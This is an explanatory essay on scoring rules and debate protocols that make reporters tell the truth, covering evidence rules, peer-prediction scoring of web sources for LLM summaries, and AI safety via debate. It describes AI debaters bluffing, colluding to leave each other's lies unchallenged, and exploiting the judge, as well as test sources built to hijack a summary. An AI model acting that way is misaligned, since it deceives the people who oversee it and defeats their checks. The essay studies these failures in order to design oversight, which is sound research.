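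The remaining lie is the firm's claim of "low", which only its own survey can disprove. The organisation now says "medium", which lacks full support until the firm shows the survey, so the firm shows it to avoid the small charge. If the firm still claimed "low", it would pay 1 because the two claims imply different evidence for the firm. That is more than a larger project is worth to it, so it says "medium" too.

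The rule doesn't directly fine a firm for saying "low" while showing a survey that rules out "low". Such a fine would give the firm a reason to hide the survey. Banerjee and colleagues put getting the evidence first because their later comparisons depend on it.

In equilibrium, both reporters tell the truth and show all their evidence, so neither has to pay, but they must still believe that they would have to pay if they didn't. If there are at least three reporters and the judge can use a lottery, the largest possible payment can be as small as the judge likes. The lottery divides the decision among many rounds of reports. With 1,000 rounds, each settles the outcome with a probability of about 1/1,000, so lying in one round gains a reporter less than 0.001. The first round uses a scaled-down version of the rule above. In later rounds, the first reporter to depart from the agreed first-round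 report pays a fine slightly larger than that gain, so no reporter wants to be the first and none departs.

The largest payment in the basic rule is a few times what the decision is worth, whereas a judge who audits a lone reporter one time in 100 needs a penalty of 99 times the reporter's gain. The payments can be this small because rival reporters already know the truth and what evidence everyone holds. Each reporter must also be able to show all her evidence at once. If showing evidence is costly, the rule still works with larger payments, as long as the judge knows an upper limit on the cost.

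### When reporters can't be sure what evidence exists

Reporters who know the truth may not know which documents their rivals have. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) shows that a reporter can exploit this uncertainty by sometimes withholding evidence.

Suppose both litigants know whether damages are low, medium or high, and a court wants to make a different award for each level. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damages. She has it 60% of the time if damages are medium, 40% if they are high and never if they are low. If damages are medium, she can claim that they are high and show the document two-thirds of the times she has it. The court then sees the document 40% of the time, as it would if damages were high and she showed the document whenever she had it.

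Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. The available evidence differs between medium and high damages, but no rule can reliably separate them whatever the litigants' preferences. The judge can secure different outcomes in two states only if someone might have evidence that disproves the false state, or if the litigants cannot reproduce the evidence that would appear in the false state by withholding some of their own.

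Withholding can make a document appear less often, but not more often. Suppose that 5% of plaintiffs with high damages also have a document that exists only in such cases. A plaintiff with medium damages never has it, so she can't match that rate. If she claims high damages, nothing she shows disproves the claim, but the defendant can challenge it with a bet. He receives 1 if the document does not appear and pays 20 if it does. If damages are high and the plaintiff shows everything, he loses 0.05 on average. If they are medium, he always receives 1. He will therefore take the bet only if he knows the claim is false.

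Uncertain evidence also brings back the problem of rare checks. If rivals can seldom disprove a lie, a simple fine has to be large. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by asking each reporter to forecast whether the next one will disprove the agreed claim. A positive forecast triggers a small reward for showing more evidence. Once all the evidence is out, the design also rewards reporters for having predicted it correctly and fines them if their claims don't match those predictions. As a result, no payment has to be much larger than what the decision is worth. The design assumes that, given the state, the chance of one reporter having a document doesn't depend on which documents the others have.

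### A contest over who has more examples

Sometimes both sides have genuine evidence and the judge wants to know which has more. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages coincided with higher or lower productivity. She recognises 200 historical periods and believes that 40 of them include an increase. She believes 32 of these support one side and eight support the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32.

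The politician asks two economists on opposite sides to cite four cases each, and has time to check all eight. An economist who cites a case that doesn't support his side loses at once. Both can find four genuine cases, so she learns nothing when they pass the check. But the economist with 32 cases has many more ways to choose four, and she can design a contest that rewards having more choices.

One way is to publish a random ranking of every possible set of four cases for each economist, and to declare that the higher-ranked submission wins. Each economist then does best to submit the highest-ranked set he can support. The weaker side can support 70 sets and the stronger side 35,960, so the chance that the weaker side has the highest-ranked one is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

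| Cases each side cites | Sets available to the weaker side | Sets available to the stronger side | Chance that the weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 496 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 56 | 4,960 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 35,960 | 0.2% |

A politician with time for one more check could ask a single economist for nine cases, which only the stronger side has. The ranking is more useful when she is less sure of the numbers. Either way, she learns which side has more supporting cases, but not whether that side is right about the minimum wage.

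Immediate loss is a weak penalty for an economist who expects to lose anyway, but it deters false cases here because she checks every case. If she checked only one of each side's four cases, chosen at random, the weaker economist could use two genuine cases and two false ones, which would give him over 500,000 possible sets. Against an honest rival, he would have the higher-ranked set 93% of the time and escape detection half the time, so he would win about 47% of debates instead of 0.2%.

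The politician can do even better if the economists know each other's cases. She randomly highlights each economist's possible sets, each with a probability of about 0.45%. A highlighted set beats any unhighlighted one, and for each pair of highlighted sets she tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side about 0.3. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side needs only one of its own to have won the toss against it. Heckett and Conitzer show that this method lets her choose the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

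The general error bounds depend on r, the ratio of the stronger side's options to the weaker side's. If debaters don't know each other's options, the ranking gives the weaker side a chance of winning no greater than its share of all the options. With 100 options against 10,000, that limit is 1/101. In some debates of this kind, no rule can bring the error below 1/(2r). If debaters do know each other's options, the error can fall faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in r.

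Finding the best rule is hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large debate. Calculating the error of a given rule is much easier if the judge can write the rule down. But in the example, a full table of who wins for each pair of submissions would have about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

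More options can even hurt the side that should win. Suppose there are three arguments that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The weaker side has one of them, chosen at random, and the stronger side has only the argument that beats it, so the judge always picks the right winner. If the stronger side had all three arguments, it would no longer know which one its rival had, and the weaker side would win at least one time in six under any rule.

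### An expert against a quack

If neither side has evidence, the judge has to rely on what it already knows. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing. Both want to be chosen, and both know which of them is the expert. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each speaker names a number, and the judge has its own estimate of the truth, which is off by at most a known margin ε.

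In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. If only one number is within ε of the judge's estimate, the judge chooses that speaker and is always right. If both are, it cannot tell them apart and is wrong half the time. Its overall chance of choosing the quack is

(ε − ε²/3)/2,

or about 5% if ε is 0.1, 21% if ε is 0.5 and 33% if ε is 1.

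When both numbers are plausible, the judge favours the more extreme one. A number near the middle of the range is more likely to fall within ε of the judge's estimate, so if the judge broke ties evenly, the quack would always report a moderate number. Favouring extreme numbers removes this advantage. The expert still has no incentive to exaggerate, because moving away from the truth makes his number less likely to fall within ε of the judge's estimate. In versions where the truth is usually moderate, the quack avoids extreme numbers.

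Hörner and Onuchic prove that a longer or more elaborate debate would not help the judge, and neither would commitment. The quack can pick a state at random and say whatever an expert would say if that state were true. If both speakers' stories fit the judge's estimate, the debate looks the same whichever of them is the expert, however many rounds it has. A second round helped in the lawyers' case because one lawyer had evidence to use against the other's claim.

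The result also depends on the judge having to choose one of the speakers without using payments. If the judge could commit to a rule and refuse both speakers, it could find out which one is the expert, since both of them know. Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare two chatbot answers and reward the one they prefer. In the model, the chatbot with access to the relevant information answers truthfully and the other makes up plausible answers. These made-up answers succeed more often when the person knows less about the subject.

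### Agreement as a substitute for documents

A judge without documents or knowledge of its own can compare reporters with one another. Peer prediction rewards a reporter for agreeing with others in ways that would be unlikely unless they had all looked at the facts. Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), the system in Jiang, Feng and Mehta's *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), uses peer prediction to decide which web pages a language model should include when it summarises an answer. Inclusion is the reward for a page's author.

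To score a page, TTS drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into separate claims. The author therefore can't choose the claims on which TTS will judge the page. A language model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. For every pair of pages, the score is

(how often they agree on the same claim) − (how often they agree when TTS compares different claims).

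The second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the facts. Suppose half the claims are true, every page takes a position on each, and careful pages are right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Two careful pages agree on the same claim 82% of the time, and one page's answer to one claim matches the other's answer to a different claim 50% of the time. Each therefore scores 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. A careful page that reverses a quarter of its answers scores 0.16 against one that reverses none. A page that supports every claim scores 0, because it agrees with its peers as often on different claims as on the same one.

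Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, an author does at least as well by researching and reporting honestly as by any other strategy, and strictly better than by reporting without research. If the chance of inclusion rises linearly with the score, honest reporting is strictly best even with few claims. These results require the other pages to be informative on average, their errors to be independent, and inclusion to be worth more to the author than the effort of research.

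TTS itself includes any page whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. With the accuracy above, the proof for a limited number of claims then needs about 2,600 of them to guarantee that no author could gain more than 5% of the value of inclusion by reversing a quarter of its answers. The bound is cautious, so a page might be reliable with far fewer, but an ordinary web summary contains nowhere near 2,600.

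Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on questions from two datasets, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, they used a language model to write seven sources. Five gave the correct answer, one gave a plausible false answer, and one contained instructions meant to hijack the summary. The table shows how often the final summary gave the correct answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
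|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary with an instruction to keep majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary of claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but the set-up favours a method based on agreement, because most sources were correct and the four most detailed paraphrased the same reference answer. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made a truthful source reverse more and more of its answers, and its score fell steadily.

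The experiment also included four sources that contradicted every claim. A score based on majority agreement rewarded these sources and ranked the hijacking source above the truthful ones. TTS gave the four sources scores near zero and kept the truthful ones on top. But if every other author answers without looking at the evidence, an honest page also scores zero and its author has wasted the effort. If most other pages are systematically wrong, an honest page scores below zero and its author would do better to lie.

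### When reporters make deals

Opposed interests can rule out collusion. If the defendant pays the damages himself, he loses exactly what the plaintiff gains from a higher award, so no bribe could make both better off. But if an insurer pays, the plaintiff can ask for 80 instead of 50 and offer the defendant's side part of the extra 30 not to challenge her claim.

In the building project example, an informal pact is hard to sustain because the firm can break it and collect the payment of 5 for disproving a rival's claim. A binding contract, however, could require the firm to return the money. Two parties may also escape a contract that fines them both for disagreeing, since they can save money by replacing it after they disagree.

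Banerjee and colleagues discuss an example from Maskin and Moore (1999) in which a seller can pay to improve a product before selling it. The buyer can see whether she did so, but a court can't. If the improvement costs more than half the value it adds, no contract that survives renegotiation can give her enough incentive to make it. Evidence can solve this problem. If the seller can prove that she improved the product, the contract can require the buyer to pay her a fine if he refuses to trade. Because the fine goes to the seller, the two have no shared loss to avoid by renegotiating.

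Peer prediction is more exposed to collusion because it measures only agreement. Colluding reporters score nothing if they always give the same answer, but can score very well by copying a varied set of false answers. Suppose some of nine pages copy a single invented text, which supports half the claims and contradicts the other half, regardless of which are true. Two copies always agree on the same claim and agree half the time on different claims, so they score 0.5 against each other, compared with 0.32 for two careful pages. Copies score 0 against honest pages.

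With four copies and five careful pages, the copies average 0.19 and the careful pages 0.16. Even when only two of the nine pages are copies, those two average just over 0.06, the inclusion threshold Jiang and colleagues used in most of their tests. The copying doesn't have to be deliberate. Several websites may reprint the same mistaken news story, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation unless the judge can tell that they share a source.

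## How should a debate be scored so that conceding beats bluffing?

Reporters who gain by agreeing with one another may have no reason to expose a shared mistake, so a judge may prefer rivals who can win only if their opponent loses. AI safety researchers have proposed debates of this kind to help people check answers from AI systems that know more than they do. But a debater who has run out of honest arguments may do better by making one up than by conceding.

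### The zero-sum game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate copies of themselves. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater gains exactly what the other loses), so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

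In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge favours Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stays on this one line of argument. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to her original answer, Alaska.

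Unlike opposing lawyers, the debaters can choose the same side, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They say only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't.

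### When the game favours the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simpler version that they can solve. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge updates its estimate correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater's score rises as its own answer gets closer to the judge's final estimate and as its opponent's answer gets further from it.

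The debaters in this model never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave such lies out because the judge can test any one feature, so an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could penalise it. The check is perfect, as in the supplier example, but here a rival tells the judge where to look. The debaters can still mislead the judge by choosing what to reveal.

Suppose each debater has time to reveal N features. If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal them all, so both do best to give the true answer. If it depends on N + 1, the debate can fail completely. For example, suppose the question is whether a machine passed all ten of its inspections, and the judge thinks it had a 10% chance of passing each one. The machine did pass them all, but each debater can reveal only nine features. If one reveals nine passes and the other reveals irrelevant features,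 such as the colour of the paint, the judge's estimate ends at 10%. Both debaters therefore do best to answer "10%" from the start, even though either could have proved with one more turn that the right answer was 100%.

On other questions, whoever speaks last has too much power. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge thinks any given switch is almost certainly off. Each time a debater shows a switch that is on, the judge confidently changes its mind. A dishonest debater can also waste time by revealing an unlikely problem, which the honest one must spend a turn or more explaining away. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

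Debates work more smoothly when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. The debaters then show their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. But a short debate can still favour the side with a few striking facts. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. One side has three documents that each triple the odds in its favour, and the other has ten that each halve those odds. If each side shows three, the judge ends up 77% sure of the first side's claim, but would be only 2.6% sure after seeing all 13.

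### Why a losing debater keeps arguing

Most real debates include claims that the judge can't test directly, so debaters can bluff. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Bob has refuted Alice's answer, and she has no honest reply. If she concedes, she gets −1. If she bluffs and wins with probability b, her expected score is 2b − 1, which is better than −1 for any b above zero. Even a 5% chance of fooling the judge raises her expected score to −0.9. Increasing the penalty for losing doesn't help, because she gets the same penalty if she concedes.

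Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, in which a player who is behind may start a large fight. The fight lowers her expected final score but raises her chance of winning, which is all that counts. In a debate, the same motive might lead Alice to search for a subtle argument that turns out to be right, or to lie.

One remedy they suggest is for the judge to give Alice any score from −1 to 1, and Bob its negative. Suppose much of Alice's answer was right, so conceding would leave her with −0.2. Bluffing has a 30% chance of raising her score to 0.5 and a 70% chance of lowering it to −0.9, which averages −0.48, so she concedes. If only winning mattered, she would take the 30% chance. Graded scores keep the game zero-sum, but they require the judge to do more than pick a winner, and they can't deter a debater whose answer is so bad that it will score −1 anyway.

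Irving and colleagues also consider using a new pair of debaters at each step, so that no debater has to defend an earlier one's mistake. The judge would then have to score each pair of statements separately, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate. Similarly, a beginner can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

### Scoring each rebuttal as it comes

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski's post on an AI safety forum, proposes scoring every statement and dropping the zero-sum rule. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random, which may happen after any turn. The judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will rebut it. A debater who appears to decisively rebut the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something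 unconvincing scores 0. Points accumulate over the debate.

In the post's example, a user has found a $100 bill and asks how to spend it. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the user's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second AI concedes. Both AIs finish on −1, but both would have finished on 0 if the second had conceded at the start.

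Demski assumes that every bad argument has a rebuttal that the debaters can find and the judge would accept. If both debaters are otherwise honest and the debate is likely to continue, the opponent will then answer a false rebuttal with a true one, so conceding is better. Because points accumulate, this holds however badly a debater has done so far. A debater on −2 has as much to lose from another bluff as a debater on 0, whereas a debater who is sure to lose a win-or-lose game has nothing more to lose by bluffing.

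### When one bluff pays

We can work out how large the penalty L for being on the wrong end of a rebuttal has to be. Suppose Bob has made a sound argument, and Alice knows a false rebuttal that will convince the judge at first. Conceding adds 0 to her score. Bluffing gains her 1 immediately. The debate then stops with probability p, and she keeps the point. If it continues, Bob successfully rebuts her with probability r, and she loses L. She therefore expects

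1 − r(1 − p)L

from the bluff, so it does worse than conceding when

L > 1/(r(1 − p)).

This is the same threshold as for a supplier whose payment the judge can't recover, because Alice keeps her first point even if Bob rebuts her.

A penalty of 1 is never enough, because r(1 − p) can't be greater than 1. Alice's expected gain is zero if Bob always has a successful rebuttal and the debate never stops early, and positive in every other case. A penalty of 2 works if r(1 − p) is more than one half. The table shows what Alice expects if the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn.

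| Chance of a successful rebuttal (r) | Penalty must exceed | Value of bluffing at L = 1 | Value of bluffing at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | +0.19 | −0.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.59 | +0.37 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | 5.56 | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Demski's penalty of 2 therefore deters the bluff if Bob can rebut it nine times in ten, but not if he can rebut it only half the time. His rebuttals might fail half the time because flaws are hard to find, or because the judge doesn't understand the flaws Bob points out.

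Raising the stakes of a zero-sum game wouldn't help. If Bob gained whatever Alice lost from a rebuttal, Alice would also gain whatever Bob lost from one of hers. The gain and the penalty would always be equal, as they are when L is 1. Demski's rule avoids this by making the loser of each exchange lose one point more than the winner gains.

### When false rebuttals also convince

The judge's verdict depends on which arguments seem convincing, so an honest debater can incur the penalty too. Suppose Alice opens with a false answer and Bob knows a true rebuttal. He gains 1 by making it. If the debate continues, Alice then convinces the judge with a false reply with probability f, and Bob loses L. If the exchange ends there, he should speak only when 1 − f(1 − p)L is positive. Deterring bluffs without silencing honest debaters therefore requires

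1/(r(1 − p)) < L < 1/(f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1, r = 0.9 and f = 0.2, any penalty between 1.23 and 5.56 works. If f rises to 0.6, the upper limit falls to 1.85, so a penalty of 2 makes Bob concede to a lie he could have refuted. As with checks that make mistakes, no penalty works if false replies succeed as often as true ones, so the scheme still depends on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In a discussion of the post with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Demski accepts that false replies would have to succeed less than half the time and calls this a high bar.

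How often Alice makes a false reply also depends on what she expects from Bob. If she expects him to refute a false reply, she won't make one, so Bob can safely expose her first lie. But if Bob expects her to reply with something false but convincing, he concedes immediately and the lie stands. The game can therefore have several equilibria, only one of which is honest. In the equilibrium where Bob always concedes, Alice has no reason to prefer a true opening answer, because opening answers earn no points.

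A judge can't easily tell these equilibria apart, because in both cases the judge sees one statement followed by a concession. Honest debaters also concede as soon as they can, since they have no objection to a true answer. Early concessions are also a problem for training because, as Demski notes, systems that always concede get little practice at refuting lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could follow in their own game, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

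### The case for keeping the game zero-sum

Kovařík made the main argument against such rules in an earlier post, which Demski quotes. Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by five percentage points but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose the debate is otherwise even, and the five points apply when the judge isn't confused. If she points out the flaw, she wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge 10%. If confusion counts as a draw, her expected score is 0.09, compared with 0 if she stays silent, so she points out the flaw. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, her expected score for pointing it out is −0.01, so she stays silent. The judge would then miss the most important fact because of a rule meant to encourage clear debates.

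This example doesn't apply directly to Demski's rule, which has no penalty for confusing debates, but Kovařík's wider worry does. When the game isn't zero-sum, the debaters may score higher as a pair by leaving each other's mistakes alone. Under the +1/−2 rule, each successful rebuttal lowers the pair's combined score by one point, so two debaters who never criticise each other both score higher than two who take turns doing so. Demski compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by making the other lose more.

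Rewarding both debaters for honesty has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues point out that the judge has no independent definition of honesty to reward. Two debaters could therefore agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

Demski thinks the right kind of training could prevent collusion. The value of each statement depends only on how the judge receives it and on the reply that follows, so a designer could train the debaters to look no further ahead than that. Such a debater would rebut now to score the point, without considering whether its silence might lead its opponent to stay silent later. This would make a pact of silence harder to sustain, but it would not remove the fear of a false reply, because that reply comes on the next turn.

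His rule might also work better with tools that detect lying. If a developer could see inside a model and penalise it for planning to deceive, the penalty would suit a game in which both debaters are supposed to be honest. Demski argues that the same penalty could stall a zero-sum debate, because the second debater has to find a plausible lie once the first has given the best answer. The rule's advantage is smaller if the debaters answer at the same time, because both can then give the true answer and draw.

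### How much the new scoring adds

In the comments below the post, Shah questioned whether the +1/−2 rule was needed. If every chain of false replies ends before the debate does, the honest debater always gets the last word, so honesty wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring even if the liar keeps arguing as long as it can. But if every argument, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, the debaters can't tell from the game which arguments are honest, so no way of scoring the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

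Demski largely agreed, and added a note to the post conceding that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. He had wanted to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but a debater can do that only if there is always another convincing false reply. He still thought such replies might exist but be hard to find during training. If so, a dishonest debater would tend to run out of them under zero-sum scoring too.

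The rule may still be useful between these extremes. Suppose the judge in a win-or-lose debate sides with whoever made the last convincing statement. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, a losing debater who bluffs will get away with it at least 19% of the time. Under the +1/−2 rule, that debater would rather concede, so the judge never hears the bluff. But this benefit disappears if r falls to about 0.56 or less, and honest debaters start to concede if f rises above about 0.56. A designer would need to measure r and f before choosing a penalty.

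Later designs have mostly kept zero-sum scoring and changed other rules. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* offers an honest equilibrium among others, whereas *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires a successful protocol to give correct answers to almost all questions in every equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further with a protocol in which following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for each debater. Training may still fail to find a good equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* reports that language models trained in a prover-estimator debate settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

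## What if the argument for a claim is too long to check?

A scoring rule can reward Bob for exposing the flaw in Alice's argument only if he can find it. If the argument is long, he may know that it contains a flaw and still be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way the debate itself could go wrong.

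### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these 100 claims is false, but to identify it Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he picks a range anyway, Alice splits it into 100 smaller ones and continues, which she can do without knowing where the factor is.

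A judge who checks one of the 100 parts at random catches the lie 1% of the time. By the formula for occasional checks, the penalty L must be at least 99 times the gain g. If each part splits into another 100, L must be at least 9,999 times g.

The supplier's check passed 95% of supported claims and 20% of false ones. With that check, honest debaters would stop speaking if the penalty were more than 19 times the gain. A liar whose argument has one false part in 100 passes 94.25% of the time. A penalty of 16.4 times the gain is enough to deter her, because the judge also rejects some of her sound parts, but it leaves honest debaters with only 13% of the gain on average.

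### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob then names one step he says is wrong and the earlier steps it relies on. The judge reads only those steps and checks whether the disputed one follows from the others. Alice wins if it does, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

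Bob can check the whole argument, so he will find any wrong step. A false claim therefore always loses, as it would if the judge checked everything, and any penalty above zero deters it. The honest debater wins even if her rival has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that honest debaters do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, while the judge does far less. For an argument of T steps, each debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T, but the number of human judgements stays fixed.

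In another version, Alice states only what the calculation should look like halfway through. Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. An argument of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. Bob knows which half to choose because he has run the calculation himself.

Alice can't use the argument about factors under these rules, because she would have to write a step for each possible factor, and a 600-digit number has about 10^300 of them below its square root. The rules therefore exclude the obfuscated argument, but they also exclude true claims whose full justification is too long to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes a large piece of software. The system would have to explain how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in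 advance.

Many steps in an argument also depend on opinion. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She must state how likely a person is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people whether they agree with her, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

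Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of judgements the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, though, the constants in their proof require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would need a weaker guarantee or a tighter proof.

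### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice earns the most by finding mistakes in his probabilities. She doesn't have to write out the whole argument, and Bob doesn't have to find its flaw.

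1. Alice answers a question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the parts. The protocol draws one combination at random, and an agreed rule, such as "yes if most parts are true", turns it into an answer to the original claim.
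4. Alice earns a reward if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one part to dispute. Bob's probability for that part is now the one in question, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with more at stake.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the disputed part is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

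Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Suppose p is Bob's earlier probability, and m is 1 if the answer in step 4 is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Let a be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With the rounds numbered downwards from d to 0, her reward in round k is

(1/ρ)^k × a × (m − p).

The opening reward is (1/ρ)^(d+1), where ρ measures how fragile the protocol allows an argument to be. The stakes are multiplied by ρ from each round to the next.

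On average, m equals the probability that Bob's new estimates imply for the original claim. If his new estimates agree with his old one, Alice's expected profit from that round is zero. If they disagree, she can expect to profit by predicting the direction of the difference.

### One round with numbers

Suppose a batch counts as safe if at least two of three samples are clean. All three are clean, and Alice knows it. She says "safe" and splits the claim into one part for each sample. She then picks a sample, and the judge tests it. With ρ = 2 and a single split, the opening reward is 1/4, the stake in the first round is 1/2, and the stake at the judge's test is 1.

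If Bob is honest, he says that the batch is certainly safe and that every sample is certainly clean, and Alice gets only the opening reward. If he instead says the batch has a 40% chance of being safe, Alice's expected opening reward falls to 0.10, and she replies that 40% is too low.

Bob can now admit that all three samples are clean, which implies that the batch is safe and contradicts his 40%. Or he can stay consistent by claiming a 60% chance that some pair of samples is contaminated, with each pair equally likely. Each sample then has a 60% chance of being clean. Alice picks one sample and says that 60% is too low, and the judge finds that the sample is clean.

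| What Bob does | Opening reward | First round | Judge's test | Alice's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 40%, then admits the samples are clean | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Says 40%, then keeps his estimates consistent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth. The stakes have to grow because otherwise he might save more by lying early than he loses when Alice exposes him later.

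Suppose instead that Alice falsely claims that the number is prime, with the same stakes. Bob runs a quick test and says there is no chance that it is prime, so Alice gets no opening reward. She then splits the possible factors into 100 ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his first answer, so Alice's expected reward from the first round is also zero.

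Bob's estimates imply that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice picks a range, says that 99% is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.01 if the range contains no factor, which happens 99% of the time, and loses 0.99 if it contains one. Her false claim therefore earns her nothing on average, even though nobody has found the flaw.

### Why the argument has to be stable

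Bob can use the same estimates against a true claim. If the number is prime, he can again say that it isn't and that one unknown range contains a factor. Alice picks a range, and the judge finds no factor in it. Because Bob has spread his lie over 100 parts, his error on each part is very small, so Alice earns 0.01, compared with at least 0.25 in the example with the samples.

The protocol therefore guarantees a good payoff only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

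Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the conclusion, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. The conclusion is therefore certain to fail only if the supporting studies have, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. The argument about factors is much more fragile. It fails if any one of its 100 parts is false, so its ρ is 100.

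An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found the error and fixed it by using each part's overall probability instead.

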